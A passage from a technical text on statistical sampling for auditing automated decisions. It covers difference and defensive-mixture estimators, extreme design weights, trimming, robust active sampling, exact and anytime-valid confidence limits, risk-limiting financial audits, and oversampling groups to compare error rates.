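The difference estimator needs new reviews for every period it covers. Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues try to avoid this in Amazon's catalogue monitoring by reusing earlier reviews. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring* estimates an impact-weighted error rate, the share of customer attention, such as page visits, that goes to products with incorrect information.

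At the start of each cycle, people check a random sample of products. The reviews show how often a classifier flags defective products (its true positive rate) and how often it flags correct ones (its false positive rate). Until the next cycle, the classifier checks the catalogue alone, and a formula corrects the weighted share of products it flags:

estimated rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

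Suppose the classifier flags half of the defective products and 5% of the correct ones. If 5% of customer attention goes to defective products, the flagged share is 0.5 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 7.25%. The formula gives (7.25 − 5)/(50 − 5) = 5%, the true share.

In simulations with a million products and 1,000 initial reviews, using the raw flags overstated the rate by up to 350%. The correction performed best when Sadinle and colleagues applied it at many score thresholds and took the median. Its bias was then below about 6% of the true rate in every case they tested.

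Unlike the difference estimator, this method is valid only if both classifier rates stay the same between cycles. In its simple form, it also assumes that these rates do not depend on how much attention a product receives. If the false positive rate in the example rose from 5% to 6% without anyone noticing, the flagged share would be 8.2% and the formula would give a defect rate of 7.1% instead of 5%, even though only the classifier had changed.

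Sadinle and colleagues plan to start with short cycles, perhaps of a month, and lengthen them if tests repeatedly find no change in the classifier's rates. Such tests can easily miss a change that matters. If 900 of the 1,000 products in each initial sample are correct, the difference between two estimated false positive rates has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a test would usually miss a real increase of one point. A small random sample of new reviews in every period would be a safer way to save effort, because auditors could use it to correct for the classifier's current mistakes.

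## Extreme weights and defensive mixtures

A single review can dominate an audit's estimate if the reviewed decision had a very small chance of selection. Among 100,000 decisions, one with an inclusion probability of 0.0001 has a design weight of 10,000. If a reviewer finds it wrong, this adds 10,000 errors to the estimate, or 10 percentage points to the estimated error rate. In Basu's circus story, the estimated total weight of the herd would similarly have been absurdly high if the draw had selected Jumbo, an elephant with a very small chance of selection.

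### Confidently wrong scores

Large weights do little harm if the score is accurate. In the running example, the square-root rule gives a decision an inclusion probability of 0.0001, and so a weight of 10,000, if its predicted chance of being wrong is about 1 in 1.3 million. If that prediction is accurate, 2,000 such decisions contain 0.0015 errors on average, so a reviewer will almost never find an error with that weight.

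The danger comes from decisions that the score rates as safe but are often wrong. Suppose 2,000 of the low-band claims arrive on a new form that the system misreads. It gets 400 of them wrong, while its score gives each claim a 1 in 1.3 million chance of error. The month still has 1,200 errors in total, and the auditor plans 1,000 reviews with Poisson sampling and the square-root rule.

| Decisions | Number | Predicted chance of error | Wrong decisions | Inclusion probability | Design weight | Average number of errors found |
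|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low band, new form | 2,000 | 1 in 1.3 million | 400 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.04 |
| Low band, other | 88,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 0.0080 | 124 | 0.4 |
| Middle band | 9,000 | 5% | 450 | 0.0255 | 39 | 11.5 |
| High band | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 0.0624 | 16 | 18.7 |

About 96% of samples contain none of the 400 errors on the new form, and in these the estimate averages about 0.8%, although the true rate is 1.2%. The auditor calculates a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points and reports an interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.1%. In the other 4% of samples, the estimate is about 10.8% or more. Across all samples, the estimates average 1.2%, as expected in theory, but their true standard error is 2.0 points. That is about six times the standard error of a uniform sample and twelve times what the auditor usually calculates.

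Most samples look precise because, as with the over-concentrated allocation, they leave out the heavy errors, so the calculated standard error doesn't account for them.

The same problem arises in importance sampling, a computer simulation technique that simulates rare events more often than they would occur and then weights the results to correct for this. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, lists three checks: the average weight should be close to its expected value, the effective sample size should be reasonably large, and a few cases should not dominate the calculated variance. But Hesterberg warns that very large weights may be impossible to detect from the sample, which may contain no cases from the neglected region. In the example, 82% of samples contain no claim on the new form.

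An auditor can avoid this difficulty because they know the inclusion probabilities of all 100,000 decisions before the draw. Sorting them shows that the smallest is 0.0001, and that one error in a decision with that probability would add 10 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

### Kish's effective sample size

The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced the design effect in 1965. It is the variance of an estimate under the design used, divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same number of reviews. The effective sample size is the number of reviews divided by the design effect. If the design effect is 2, 1,000 reviews are as informative as a simple random sample of 500.

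Kish also gave a formula that requires only the design weights *w*ᵢ of the *n* sampled decisions:

design effect = *n* Σ *w*ᵢ² / (Σ *w*ᵢ)² = 1 + CV²

effective sample size = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, their standard deviation divided by their mean. If all the weights are equal, CV is zero and the effective sample size is *n*. If the standard deviation is as large as the mean, the effective sample size is *n*/2.

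The formula is convenient because it gives one number for all the rates an auditor might estimate, but it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the errors. Elvira (2018) describes the effective sample size in importance sampling as a ratio of the variances of two estimators, which depends on what the auditor measures. The table compares Kish's formula with this ratio for the plain error rate, using designs from earlier examples with 1,000 reviews.

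| Design | Effective sample size, Kish's formula | Effective sample size, ratio of variances |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to page count, which is unrelated to error | 360 | 360 |
| Proportional allocation | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Neyman allocation | 860 | 1,540 |
| Equal allocation | 410 | 890 |
| Over-concentrated allocation | 120 | 290 |
| Square-root rule with the misread form | 320 | 30 |

The formula is correct for page counts. For Neyman allocation, it suggests that unequal sampling wasted 140 reviews, although the design is as precise as a simple random sample of 1,540. The formula does not capture this gain because the gain comes from giving small weights to the decisions most likely to be wrong.

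With the misread form, the formula is too optimistic by a factor of more than ten, because a third of all errors have the largest weights. The figure of 320 also uses the inclusion probabilities of the whole frame. An auditor who applied the formula to a sample with no new-form claims would get about 850, and adding a single new-form claim, right or wrong, would lower this to about 105.

A low value from Kish's formula is therefore a reason to look for extreme weights, but a high value does not show that the estimate is precise. Before drawing the sample, the auditor can run a better check by recalculating the expected variance with more pessimistic predictions. In the example, the expected standard error is 0.28 points with the score's predictions. It rises to 0.53 points if the auditor assumes that 1% of the claims on the new form are wrong. This increase is a strong warning, even though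 the assumed 1% is far below the true share of 20%.

### Blending in a uniform sample

A defensive mixture limits the weights by combining two sampling designs. Hesterberg proposed it for simulations. In an audit, the uniform design gives every decision the probability *u*ᵢ = *n*/*N*, and the risk-weighted design gives decision *i* the probability *r*ᵢ. With a uniform share *a* between 0 and 1, the blended probability is

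πᵢ = *a* *u*ᵢ + (1 − *a*) *r*ᵢ

The probabilities still add up to *n*, so the blend requires no extra reviews. Every probability is at least *an*/*N*, so the largest possible weight is *N*/(*an*). One error can therefore add at most 1/(*an*) to the estimated error rate, however many decisions the system makes. With *a* = 0.5 and 1,000 reviews of 100,000 decisions, the largest possible weight is 200, and an error can add at most 0.2 percentage points instead of 10.

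The blend also limits the variance. Under Poisson sampling, the variance of the estimated number of errors is

Σ *y*ᵢ²(1/πᵢ − 1) = Σ *y*ᵢ²/πᵢ − Σ *y*ᵢ²

The last sum is the same for every design, so only the leading term, Σ *y*ᵢ²/πᵢ, depends on the auditor's choice. Each part of the blended probability is zero or more, so πᵢ is at least *a* *u*ᵢ and at least (1 − *a*)*r*ᵢ. Dividing by a larger number gives a smaller result, which means that

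Σ *y*ᵢ²/πᵢ ≤ (1/*a*) Σ *y*ᵢ²/*u*ᵢ

Σ *y*ᵢ²/πᵢ ≤ (1/(1 − *a*)) Σ *y*ᵢ²/*r*ᵢ

With an equal blend, the leading term is at most twice that of either uniform sampling or the risk-weighted design. The proof requires no assumptions about the score or the errors. It also works for the difference estimator, with the prediction mistake *y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ in place of *y*ᵢ.

The actual loss of precision is usually much smaller than these limits. Because the function 1/*x* is convex, the blend's leading term is at most the average of the two designs' leading terms, weighted by *a* and 1 − *a*. The blend is therefore never worse than the worse of the two designs. The table shows standard errors in percentage points, first for the original running example, in which the score is accurate, and then for the example with the misread form.

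| Uniform share | Largest weight with the misread form | Standard error, accurate score | Standard error, misread form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.280 | 2.01 |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.280 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 326 | 0.283 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 198 | 0.288 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.345 | 0.345 |

If the score is accurate, an equal blend raises the standard error by only 3%. If the score badly underestimates the risk of errors on the new form, the blend cuts the standard error by more than 80%, to about that of a uniform sample. Reviewers may still miss the problem, because about 13% of the blended samples contain none of the 400 errors.

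Hesterberg generally uses a uniform share between 0.1 and 0.5 and reports that results are not very sensitive to the choice unless the share is close to zero. The higher end suits an unreliable score or a sample that must serve several purposes. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends active inference to quantities that compare pairs or larger groups of cases, and uses a fixed uniform share of 0.3.

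The safe distribution's share of the mixture matters more if the auditor learned the sampling probabilities from limited data. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) derives a two-part error bound for this case. The first part is the error in the learned distribution divided by the safe distribution's share. The second grows with that share and remains even if the learned distribution is perfect. An auditor with few past reviews should therefore use a larger uniform share, and can reduce it as reviews accumulate.

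### Details that can undo the protection

The auditor has to calculate the weights from the blended probabilities. Suppose the computer draws 500 decisions uniformly and 500 by risk, but the auditor averages separate estimates from the two halves. A claim on the new form then has a weight of 20,000 in the risk-weighted half, and one error on such a claim still adds 10 points to the averaged estimate.

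Hesterberg recommends drawing a fixed number of cases from each part, which reduces the variance, and weighting a case the same whichever part selected it. In the example, this weight is 198. If both draws select the same decision, the auditor counts its finding twice.

Uniform sampling is a poor safeguard for an impact-weighted error rate because it may miss the decisions that involve most of the money. The auditor can replace it with sampling in proportion to the stakes, without using the score. A single wrong decision can then add at most 1/(*an*) to the impact-weighted rate, unless it is one the auditor always reviews. With an equal blend and 1,000 reviews, this limit is again 0.2 percentage points.

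A defensive mixture can still be much less precise than a very good risk-weighted design. Suppose every payment is 10% too high, and the auditor draws a fixed number of payments in proportion to their amounts. Every weighted finding is then the same, so the estimate of the total overpayment has no variance. Blending in a uniform sample makes the weighted findings unequal, which adds variance. The limit of 1/(1 − *a*) applies only to the leading term, so it does not prevent this.

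Owen and Zhou solved this problem in 2000 by using the sampling probabilities as predictors in a regression. The auditor knows each design's probabilities for all decisions, so can use their totals to check how unbalanced a particular sample is. As He and Owen (2014) explain in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, the variance with the best regression coefficients is no larger than if the auditor had used only the cases allotted to the best single design, even if nobody knows which design that is. The regression matters less for rare yes-or-no errors, because Hesterberg found that it usually improves estimates of small probabilities very little.

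The mixture is especially useful when people later use the sample for another purpose. Hesterberg's case study simulated an electricity company's oil stocks to estimate the cost of shortages, which had a probability of about 0.3%. Half of the runs came from the ordinary distribution and half from distributions that made shortages more likely. With the regression estimate, this mixture was about 238 times as efficient as ordinary simulation for the expected cost of shortages, and about as good or better for most other quantities, such as the cost of storage. Without the ordinary half, the regression estimate would have been 20 times worse than ordinary simulation for those other quantities, and the counterpart of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would have been 3,000 times worse.

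### Trimming weights after the draw

An auditor who already has a sample can't change its inclusion probabilities, but can trim the weights by lowering any above a set limit to that limit. This reduces the variance but introduces a bias, because the decisions whose weights were trimmed no longer represent as many decisions as they should.

If the auditor uses the square-root rule without a mixture and trims weights above 200 to 200, each sampled error on the new form adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimated rate, just as with the equal blend. But claims on the new form have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, so the 400 errors among them add only eight errors, on average, to the estimated total. The estimated rate therefore averages 0.81% instead of 1.2%.

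| Method | Average estimate | Standard error, percentage points | Typical distance from the true rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed weights | 1.20% | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Weights trimmed to 200 | 0.81% | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Equal blend before the draw | 1.20% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The last column is the square root of the mean squared error. By this measure, trimming is far better than leaving the weights alone, and a survey statistician would have a good argument for accepting a small bias in exchange for lower variance. The argument is even stronger if the score is nearly right. If only four of the claims on the new form were wrong, trimming would reduce the standard error from 0.26 to 0.17 points and add a bias of only 0.004 points.

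The auditor cannot tell these situations apart, because the bias depends on the error rate among the decisions with the largest weights, and the sample contains hardly any of them. Trimming can also lower a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the error rate but never raise it, which suits an organisation that wants a good result. An auditor who trims should therefore fix the limit before seeing any findings and report the untrimmed estimate as well.

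*A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) argues for the more drastic step of estimating only the part of the total where the weights stay below a limit and treating the rest as negligible. In its numerical examples, this performed significantly better than a defensive mixture. The method assumes that the omitted part contributes very little, but with the misread form, that part contains a third of the errors.

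The mixture seems the better choice whenever the auditor still controls the draw, because about ten reviews go to the new form and the auditor doesn't have to assume that the claims there are correct. Trimming is a reasonable last resort for a sample that someone else designed badly. Some papers use "trimming" for both methods. Wang and colleagues, for example, use it for their mixture, which changes the probabilities before the draw and introduces no bias.

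### Robust active sampling

Active inference sends more reviews to cases where a model is uncertain, and it can produce extreme weights if the model is overconfident. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès address this by using data to choose how much to blend the active design with uniform sampling. The parameter ρ sets the blend, with ρ = 0 giving the active design and ρ = 1 giving uniform sampling. A straight-line blend gives the defensive mixture. They recommend a geometric blend instead, which raises each active probability to the power 1 − ρ and rescales the results to fit the budget.

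The geometric blend turns sampling in proportion to the chance of error into the square-root rule at ρ = ½. But it sets no fixed limit on the weights. In the example with the misread form, when the geometric blend is halfway between the square-root rule and uniform sampling, the largest weight is about 960 and the standard error is 0.65 points. With the straight-line blend, they are 198 and 0.34 points.

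The method chooses ρ in three steps:

1. People review an initial batch of cases, which counts towards the budget. A model uses these reviews to estimate the squared prediction mistake for every case, written *ê*ᵢ².
2. For each value of ρ on a grid, the computer calculates Σ *ê*ᵢ²/πᵢ, the estimated part of the variance that depends on the design.
3. The computer adds an allowance for mistakes in the *ê*ᵢ² themselves. It finds the most harmful set of changes to them whose overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares, is at most *c*. It then selects the ρ with the lowest variance in this worst case.

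The third step is necessary because the active design may itself use *ê*ᵢ. If the probabilities are proportional to *ê*ᵢ, they are the best possible ones according to the same estimates, so the second step alone would always choose ρ = 0. For a given ρ, the worst case works out as

Σ *ê*ᵢ²/πᵢ + *c* √[Σ (1/πᵢ)²]

The allowance therefore penalises large design weights, and a larger *c* moves the design towards uniform sampling. Li and colleagues choose *c* by cross-validation, which tests different values on held-back parts of the data.

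They tested the method on a Pew Research Center survey from after the 2020 US presidential election, estimating how many people approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. They measured the effective sample size as the number of labels that uniform sampling with predictions would need for the same variance. When little data was available to estimate the prediction mistakes, active sampling had much higher variance than uniform sampling. The robust method did at least as well as both at every initial batch size they tried. As the batch grew, the chosen design moved from nearly uniform towards active sampling. They found a similar pattern when estimating the relationship between age and income in Californian census data.

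Three further tests used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose texts for people to label. They estimated the share of right-leaning news articles, the effect of hedging words on the perceived politeness of requests, and the share of headlines containing misinformation. Active sampling often gave wide intervals because the model was overconfident. The robust method was essentially never worse than uniform or active sampling, and was sometimes much better than both.

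In an artificial example with 7,000 cases and 1,400 labels, the model's estimated mistakes were half the true size in one region and about a quarter too large elsewhere. The effective sample sizes were 1,400 for uniform sampling, 1,213 for active sampling and 1,491 for the robust method. Compared with uniform sampling, active sampling therefore lost 13% of the effective sample size, while the robust method added 6.5%, a useful but modest gain.

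The target coverage for every method's confidence intervals was 90%, and all three methods reached it in the Pew test at the start of the paper. They can still differ in usefulness, because a noisy method can reach the target with very wide intervals. The outcomes in these tests are also probably much more common than the errors in a typical audit, so the results provide little evidence about intervals for rare errors.

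Li and colleagues describe the robust method as never worse than uniform sampling, but their theorem covers only large samples and requires the chosen ρ to approach the best possible value. To show that ρ does so, they assume that the estimated mistakes become accurate for every case, but this assumption fails when a model has a blind spot. The theorem also does not cover the ρ chosen with the worst-case allowance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice of allowance can leave the design too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

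The initial batch may not reveal the blind spot either. In the example with the misread form, a uniform batch of 200 reviews contains an average of four claims on the new form, and about 45% of such batches contain none of the errors on that form. The model could then rate these claims as safe. A defensive mixture with a fixed share has a weaker guarantee, since it may be worse than uniform sampling by a factor of up to about 1/*a*. But that guarantee holds for any number of reviews and any pattern of errors. An auditor with little past data therefore has good reason to start with a fixed share of 0.3 to 0.5, and to tune it only after reviewing enough decisions that the score rates as safe.

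## Confidence intervals when errors are rare and weights unequal

A defensive mixture limits how far a single error can move the estimate, but the auditor still has to report how uncertain that estimate is. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can be badly wrong even when no weight is extreme.

### Why the usual interval fails

Suppose a system makes 20,000 decisions and flags 1,000 of them as risky. One per cent of the 19,000 ordinary decisions and 10% of the flagged ones are wrong, so the true error rate is 1.45%. An auditor reviews 100 decisions in each stratum, which gives design weights of 190 for ordinary decisions and 10 for flagged ones. The table shows what the auditor would report after finding ten errors among the flagged decisions, which is the average number for a sample of this size.

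| Errors found among ordinary decisions | Share of samples | Estimate | Calculated standard error, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.5% | 0.14 | 0.2% to 0.8% |
| 1 | 37% | 1.45% | 0.95 | −0.4% to 3.3% |
| 2 | 18% | 2.4% | 1.33 | −0.2% to 5.0% |
| 3 | 6% | 3.35% | 1.62 | 0.2% to 6.5% |

The true standard error is 0.95 points. In the 37% of samples without an ordinary error, the calculated standard error is far too small and the interval misses the true rate, as with the over-concentrated allocation. So this nominal 95% interval contains the true rate about 63% of the time, and nearly all the misses make the system look better than it is.

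If the auditor finds no errors in either stratum, the interval runs from zero to zero, as it does in financial audits.

The total number of reviews is a poor guide to whether the interval is reliable. In the example, the sample contains about eleven errors on average, but only one comes from the ordinary stratum, which dominates the variance. Even with 300 ordinary reviews instead of 100, about 5% of samples would contain no error from that stratum.

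### Exact limits combined across strata

For a simple random sample with yes-or-no findings, the auditor can use the same binomial upper limits that go into the Stringer bound. If the auditor allows a 2.5% chance that each limit is too low, 100 reviews give an upper limit of 3.6% if they find no errors and 17.6% if they find ten.

To combine the strata, the auditor weights each limit by the stratum's share of all decisions:

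0.95 × 3.6% + 0.05 × 17.6% = 4.3%

Each limit is too low in at most 2.5% of samples, so at least one is too low in at most 5%. The combined limit therefore has at least 95% confidence, even in small samples. The binomial formula assumes that items are drawn with replacement. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) derives the exact probability of finding no discrepancies when sampling without replacement, which is a product of terms 1 − *K*/(*N* − *j*) for *K* errors among *N* items. Using it here would lower the limit for the ordinary stratum only from 688 errors to 686.

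The auditor can divide the 5% unequally. Allowing 4.5% for the ordinary stratum and 0.5% for the flagged one lowers the combined limit to 3.9%, because the ordinary stratum has a much larger weight. The auditor must choose the division before seeing the findings.

Adding up separate limits gives a much higher upper limit than necessary when there are many strata. Suppose an auditor reviews 20 decisions in each of ten equally large strata and finds no errors. If each stratum's limit is allowed a 0.5% chance of being wrong, each limit is 23%, and the combined limit is also 23%. But if the overall error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in all 200 decisions is at most (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, however the errors are distributed among these strata. Testing all the strata together therefore gives an upper limit of 1.5%.

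Separate limits also change the best division of reviews among strata. In large samples, the combined margin is roughly proportional to Σ *W*ₕ*S*ₕ/√*n*ₕ, which is smallest when *n*ₕ is proportional to (*W*ₕ*S*ₕ)^(2/3). In the example, this would put 155 of the 200 reviews in the ordinary stratum, compared with 173 under Neyman allocation. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) uses the same two-thirds power for a design with separate intervals in each stratum.

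### The bootstrap and the largest possible value

Exact binomial limits do not apply directly when decisions have different inclusion probabilities. Putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula gives only an approximation. The Stringer bound is an option for samples drawn with probability proportional to monetary value.

The bootstrap is more flexible. It repeatedly resamples the reviewed decisions, with replacement and separately in each stratum, and recalculates the estimate each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. With one ordinary error and ten flagged ones, this gives about 0.3% to 3.5%, which avoids negative error rates. But the method assumes that the sample resembles the population. If the sample contains no ordinary errors, none of the resamples will either, so the bootstrap fails in the same 37% of cases as the normal interval.

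A third approach uses only the largest value that each weighted finding could take. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives a margin for the average of *n* independent values between 0 and *c*:

*c* × √[ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)]

where δ is the chance of error, such as 0.05. The margin requires no assumption about how often errors occur, but it grows in proportion to the largest possible value, even if no reviewer ever finds an error with that weight.

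The table compares one-sided 95% upper limits when the auditor finds no errors among ordinary decisions and ten among flagged ones. The last row uses Hoeffding's inequality and allows for the different weights in the two strata.

| Method | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Normal theory | 0.7% |
| Bootstrap | 0.8% |
| Exact limits, 5% divided equally | 4.3% |
| Exact limits, 5% divided unequally | 3.9% |
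| Hoeffding's inequality | 12.1% |

The first two limits are below the true rate of 1.45%. Hoeffding's limit is valid but probably too high to be useful. For a stratified audit with few strata, exact limits are the sensible choice.

### Intervals that stay valid while the auditor watches

All these limits assume that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. An auditor who checks the result as reviews come in, and stops once it looks good enough, can be misled at any of those checks. If the estimate is normally distributed and the auditor makes ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true value rises from 5% to about 19%.

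A confidence sequence removes this problem. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) defines it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true value simultaneously with at least the stated probability. An ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage only for a single sample size chosen beforehand.

Intervals that are reliable when an audit stops can be much less reliable when checked throughout it. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) estimated a biodiversity score from wildlife records in Kenya, using model-based intervals with a nominal level of 95.5%. The interval at the end of the audit contained the true score in 96 of 100 simulated audits, but every interval along the way contained it in only 71. With random selection of records, that number fell to 53.

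Election officials use the same idea in risk-limiting audits, which check reported results by hand-counting randomly drawn ballots. If the reported winner actually lost, the audit has a high, guaranteed chance of leading to a full count that corrects the result. Waudby-Smith and colleagues score a vote for the reported winner as 1, a vote for the loser as 0 and any other ballot as ½. Officials can stop counting once the lower end of the confidence sequence for the average exceeds ½. In a simulated audit of the Canadian riding of Waterloo, where 63,708 people voted in 2019, the audit needed about 160 ballots.

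### A risk-limiting audit of money

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu et al., 2023) extends this approach from equally important ballots to transactions of different sizes. The auditor wants to estimate *M*, the misstated share of an account's total book value, to within a chosen tolerance. If *v*ᵢ is item *i*'s share of that book value and *f*ᵢ is the misstated fraction of the item, between 0 and 1, then *M* = Σ *v*ᵢ*f*ᵢ.

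At each step, a computer selects one unreviewed item, with probability *q*ᵢ for item *i*. These probabilities may depend on earlier findings. The auditor reviews the selected item and calculates the weighted observation

*Z*ₜ = *v*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ

Dividing by the selection probability makes the observation correct on average, as with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Here the observation estimates the misstated share the auditor has not yet found. If *F*ₜ₋₁ is the share already found, *Z*ₜ equals *M* − *F*ₜ₋₁ on average.

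The construction then tests every possible value *m* of the misstated share by betting against it. Each value starts with a wealth of 1, which changes after every review:

*W*ₜ(*m*) = *W*ₜ₋₁(*m*) × [1 + λₜ(*Z*ₜ − (*m* − *F*ₜ₋₁))]

The number λₜ is the bet. A positive bet gains if the observation is higher than *m* implies, and a negative bet gains if it is lower. The auditor must fix the bet before the draw and keep it small enough that wealth cannot become negative.

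If *m* is the true value, the term in round brackets equals the average of *Z*ₜ, so the game is fair and average wealth stays at 1. If *m* is wrong, a good series of bets makes wealth grow.

For example, suppose an auditor samples from a very large number of equal payments, each either correct or entirely wrong, and bets against a misstated share of 10% with λ = −1. Each correct payment multiplies the auditor's wealth by 1.1, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.1. If 10% of payments are wrong, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. After 32 correct payments in a row, wealth is about 21 times its starting value.

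The auditor rules out a value once its wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for an error level of 0.05. Betting against the true value is like a fair game in which a gambler starts with €1 and stops on reaching €20. The gambler's average wealth must remain €1. If the chance of reaching €20 were more than 5%, these wins alone would raise the average above €1. The true value therefore has at most a 5% chance of being ruled out, however long the audit lasts. This result is Ville's inequality, and the values not ruled out form the confidence sequence. In the example, the auditor rules out a share of 10% after the 32 correct payments.

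The items already reviewed also set limits on the total misstated share that hold with certainty. If those items hold 60% of the account's value and contain misstatements worth 1% of the account's value, the total misstated share must be between 1% and 41%. Shekhar and colleagues keep only the values that satisfy both the betting test and these limits.

### What the experiments compared

Shekhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated accounts, including some with 200 transactions. On average, the large transactions were 10 to 1,000 times the size of the small ones. In one version, the large transactions were misstated by 40% to 50% and the small ones by 0.1% to 1%. In the other, these ranges were reversed. Each audit used an error level of 0.05 and stopped when its interval was no wider than 0.05.

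Selecting transactions in proportion to their value required far fewer reviews than selecting them uniformly. Over 500 trials, uniform selection without the deterministic limits required reviewing every transaction. Selection in proportion to value does better because it keeps the weighted observation between 0 and 1, which allows larger bets. Under uniform selection from 200 transactions, a transaction with 5% of the total value could produce a weighted observation as high as 10. The deterministic limits helped most when a few transactions made up much of the total value.

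When every AI score was within 10% of the true misstated fraction, selecting in proportion to value times score reduced the number of reviews further. For scores of unknown quality, Shekhar and colleagues instead selected by value and used the scores as control variates, which correct the observations much as predictions do in a difference estimator. This avoided many reviews when the scores were 90% truth and 10% random noise. It avoided fewer as the noise increased, because the method used the findings to give the scores less weight.

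Another test used real house sale prices as book values, but a computer model generated the misstatements. None of the experiments therefore shows how the method performs on errors that auditors have found. The main simulations also misstated every transaction by at least a small fraction, whereas most automated decisions are entirely right or entirely wrong.

### Tests on real errors

Lin and colleagues ran a harder test on four collections of labels that people had later corrected: wildlife photographs from Kenya, two sets of images (CIFAR-10N and ReImageNet) and words from news articles (CleanCoNLL). They aimed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, with 95.5% confidence. The table gives the median number of reviews over 100 simulated audits, each limited to 5,000 reviews. The last two rows give calculated sizes for uniform samples fixed in advance.

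| Method | Kenya | CIFAR-10N | ReImageNet | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, directed selection | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| Lin and colleagues, uniform selection | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, uniform selection with control variates | 2,016 | 2,404 | 2,631 | 233 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, selection by predicted error | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | 1,671 | 1,575 |
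| Normal interval, fixed sample | 1,481 | 1,434 | 748 | 119 |
| Serfling's bound, fixed sample | 4,154 | 4,332 | 4,112 | 4,670 |

Serfling's bound is a version of Hoeffding's that accounts for sampling without replacement. Lin and colleagues' own method also bets on weighted observations, but it divides the labels into strata and predicts the error rate in each from earlier reviews. It allocates 70% of the selection probability in proportion to stratum size times predicted standard deviation, as in Neyman allocation, and spreads the other 30% uniformly.

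Selecting in proportion to the predicted chance of error did very badly on two datasets. This fits the earlier result that such selection has no benefit for yes-or-no errors. Betting probably makes the results worse, because a label with a tiny selection probability could produce a huge observation, and the auditor must keep every bet small enough that such an observation could not bankrupt them.

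Shekhar and colleagues' control-variate method had the lowest median on CleanCoNLL, but a quarter of its audits failed to reach the target within 5,000 reviews. On the Kenyan data, its intervals contained the true rate throughout the audit in only 90 of 100 runs. If its true coverage were 95.5%, ten or more failures would occur about 1.5% of the time. Lin and colleagues' method also failed in 11 of 100 runs in one test of a different score. The theory rules out coverage below the stated level, so anyone using such software should first test its coverage on past audits.

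Other recent work treats decisions as a stream instead of a fixed list. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, let the review probability vary by case, provided it never falls below a fixed minimum. They needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average human preference between chatbots' answers with an interval 0.10 wide, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative they tried. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for yes-or-no outcomes. That guarantee assumes that the system doesn't change and that tasks are drawn independently, so updating the system during the audit would invalidate it.

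### The price of stopping at any time

A confidence sequence lets an auditor stop at any point, but its interval is usually wider than one from a sample size fixed in advance. In the betting example, ruling out a 10% error rate took 32 correct reviews in a row, while a fixed sample would need 29. If one of the first 32 payments is wrong, the betting method takes 57 reviews in total, compared with 46 for a fixed sample with one error.

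Intervals widen more for methods that use only the range of the observations. At 1,000 reviews and an error level of 0.05, a general bound that Shekhar and colleagues use in a proof is about 52% wider than Hoeffding's bound for a fixed sample. Matching the fixed-sample width would take roughly 2.3 times as many reviews.

The ratio is similar on ReImageNet, where Lin and colleagues' uniform design needed 1,539 reviews and the normal interval needed 748. On the Kenyan data, their method needed fewer reviews than the normal interval, because its strata and predictions saved more reviews than the anytime guarantee added. The normal interval's figure of 119 reviews for CleanCoNLL is misleadingly low. Only 1.2% of those labels are wrong, so about 24% of samples of that size would contain no errors, and the auditor would then calculate a standard error of zero.

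An auditor with a fixed budget and no intention of stopping early has little reason to use a confidence sequence. If the auditor plans only a few looks at the data, it is simpler to divide the error level among them. With four looks, each interval needs 98.75% confidence, which makes a normal interval 27% wider than at 95%. The same division works for exact limits. A confidence sequence is worthwhile when the auditor may stop at any point, or when the audited organisation can see interim results and press for an early end.

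## Oversampling demographic groups to compare error rates

A proportional sample contains few decisions from a small group, so an audit that estimates the overall error rate well may still be too imprecise to compare two groups. The auditor can solve this by oversampling the small group, giving its decisions a higher inclusion probability.

### Which error rates to compare

A disparity is a difference or a ratio between two groups' error rates. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses the difference between two averages, each taken over people who meet some condition, such as belonging to a group and being eligible for a benefit. The choice of condition can reverse which group has the higher error rate. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and its only mistakes are refusing eligible people.

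| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible claimants | 800 | 400 |
| Eligible claimants refused | 40 | 40 |
| All refusals | 240 | 640 |
| Wrong decisions among all claims | 4% | 4% |
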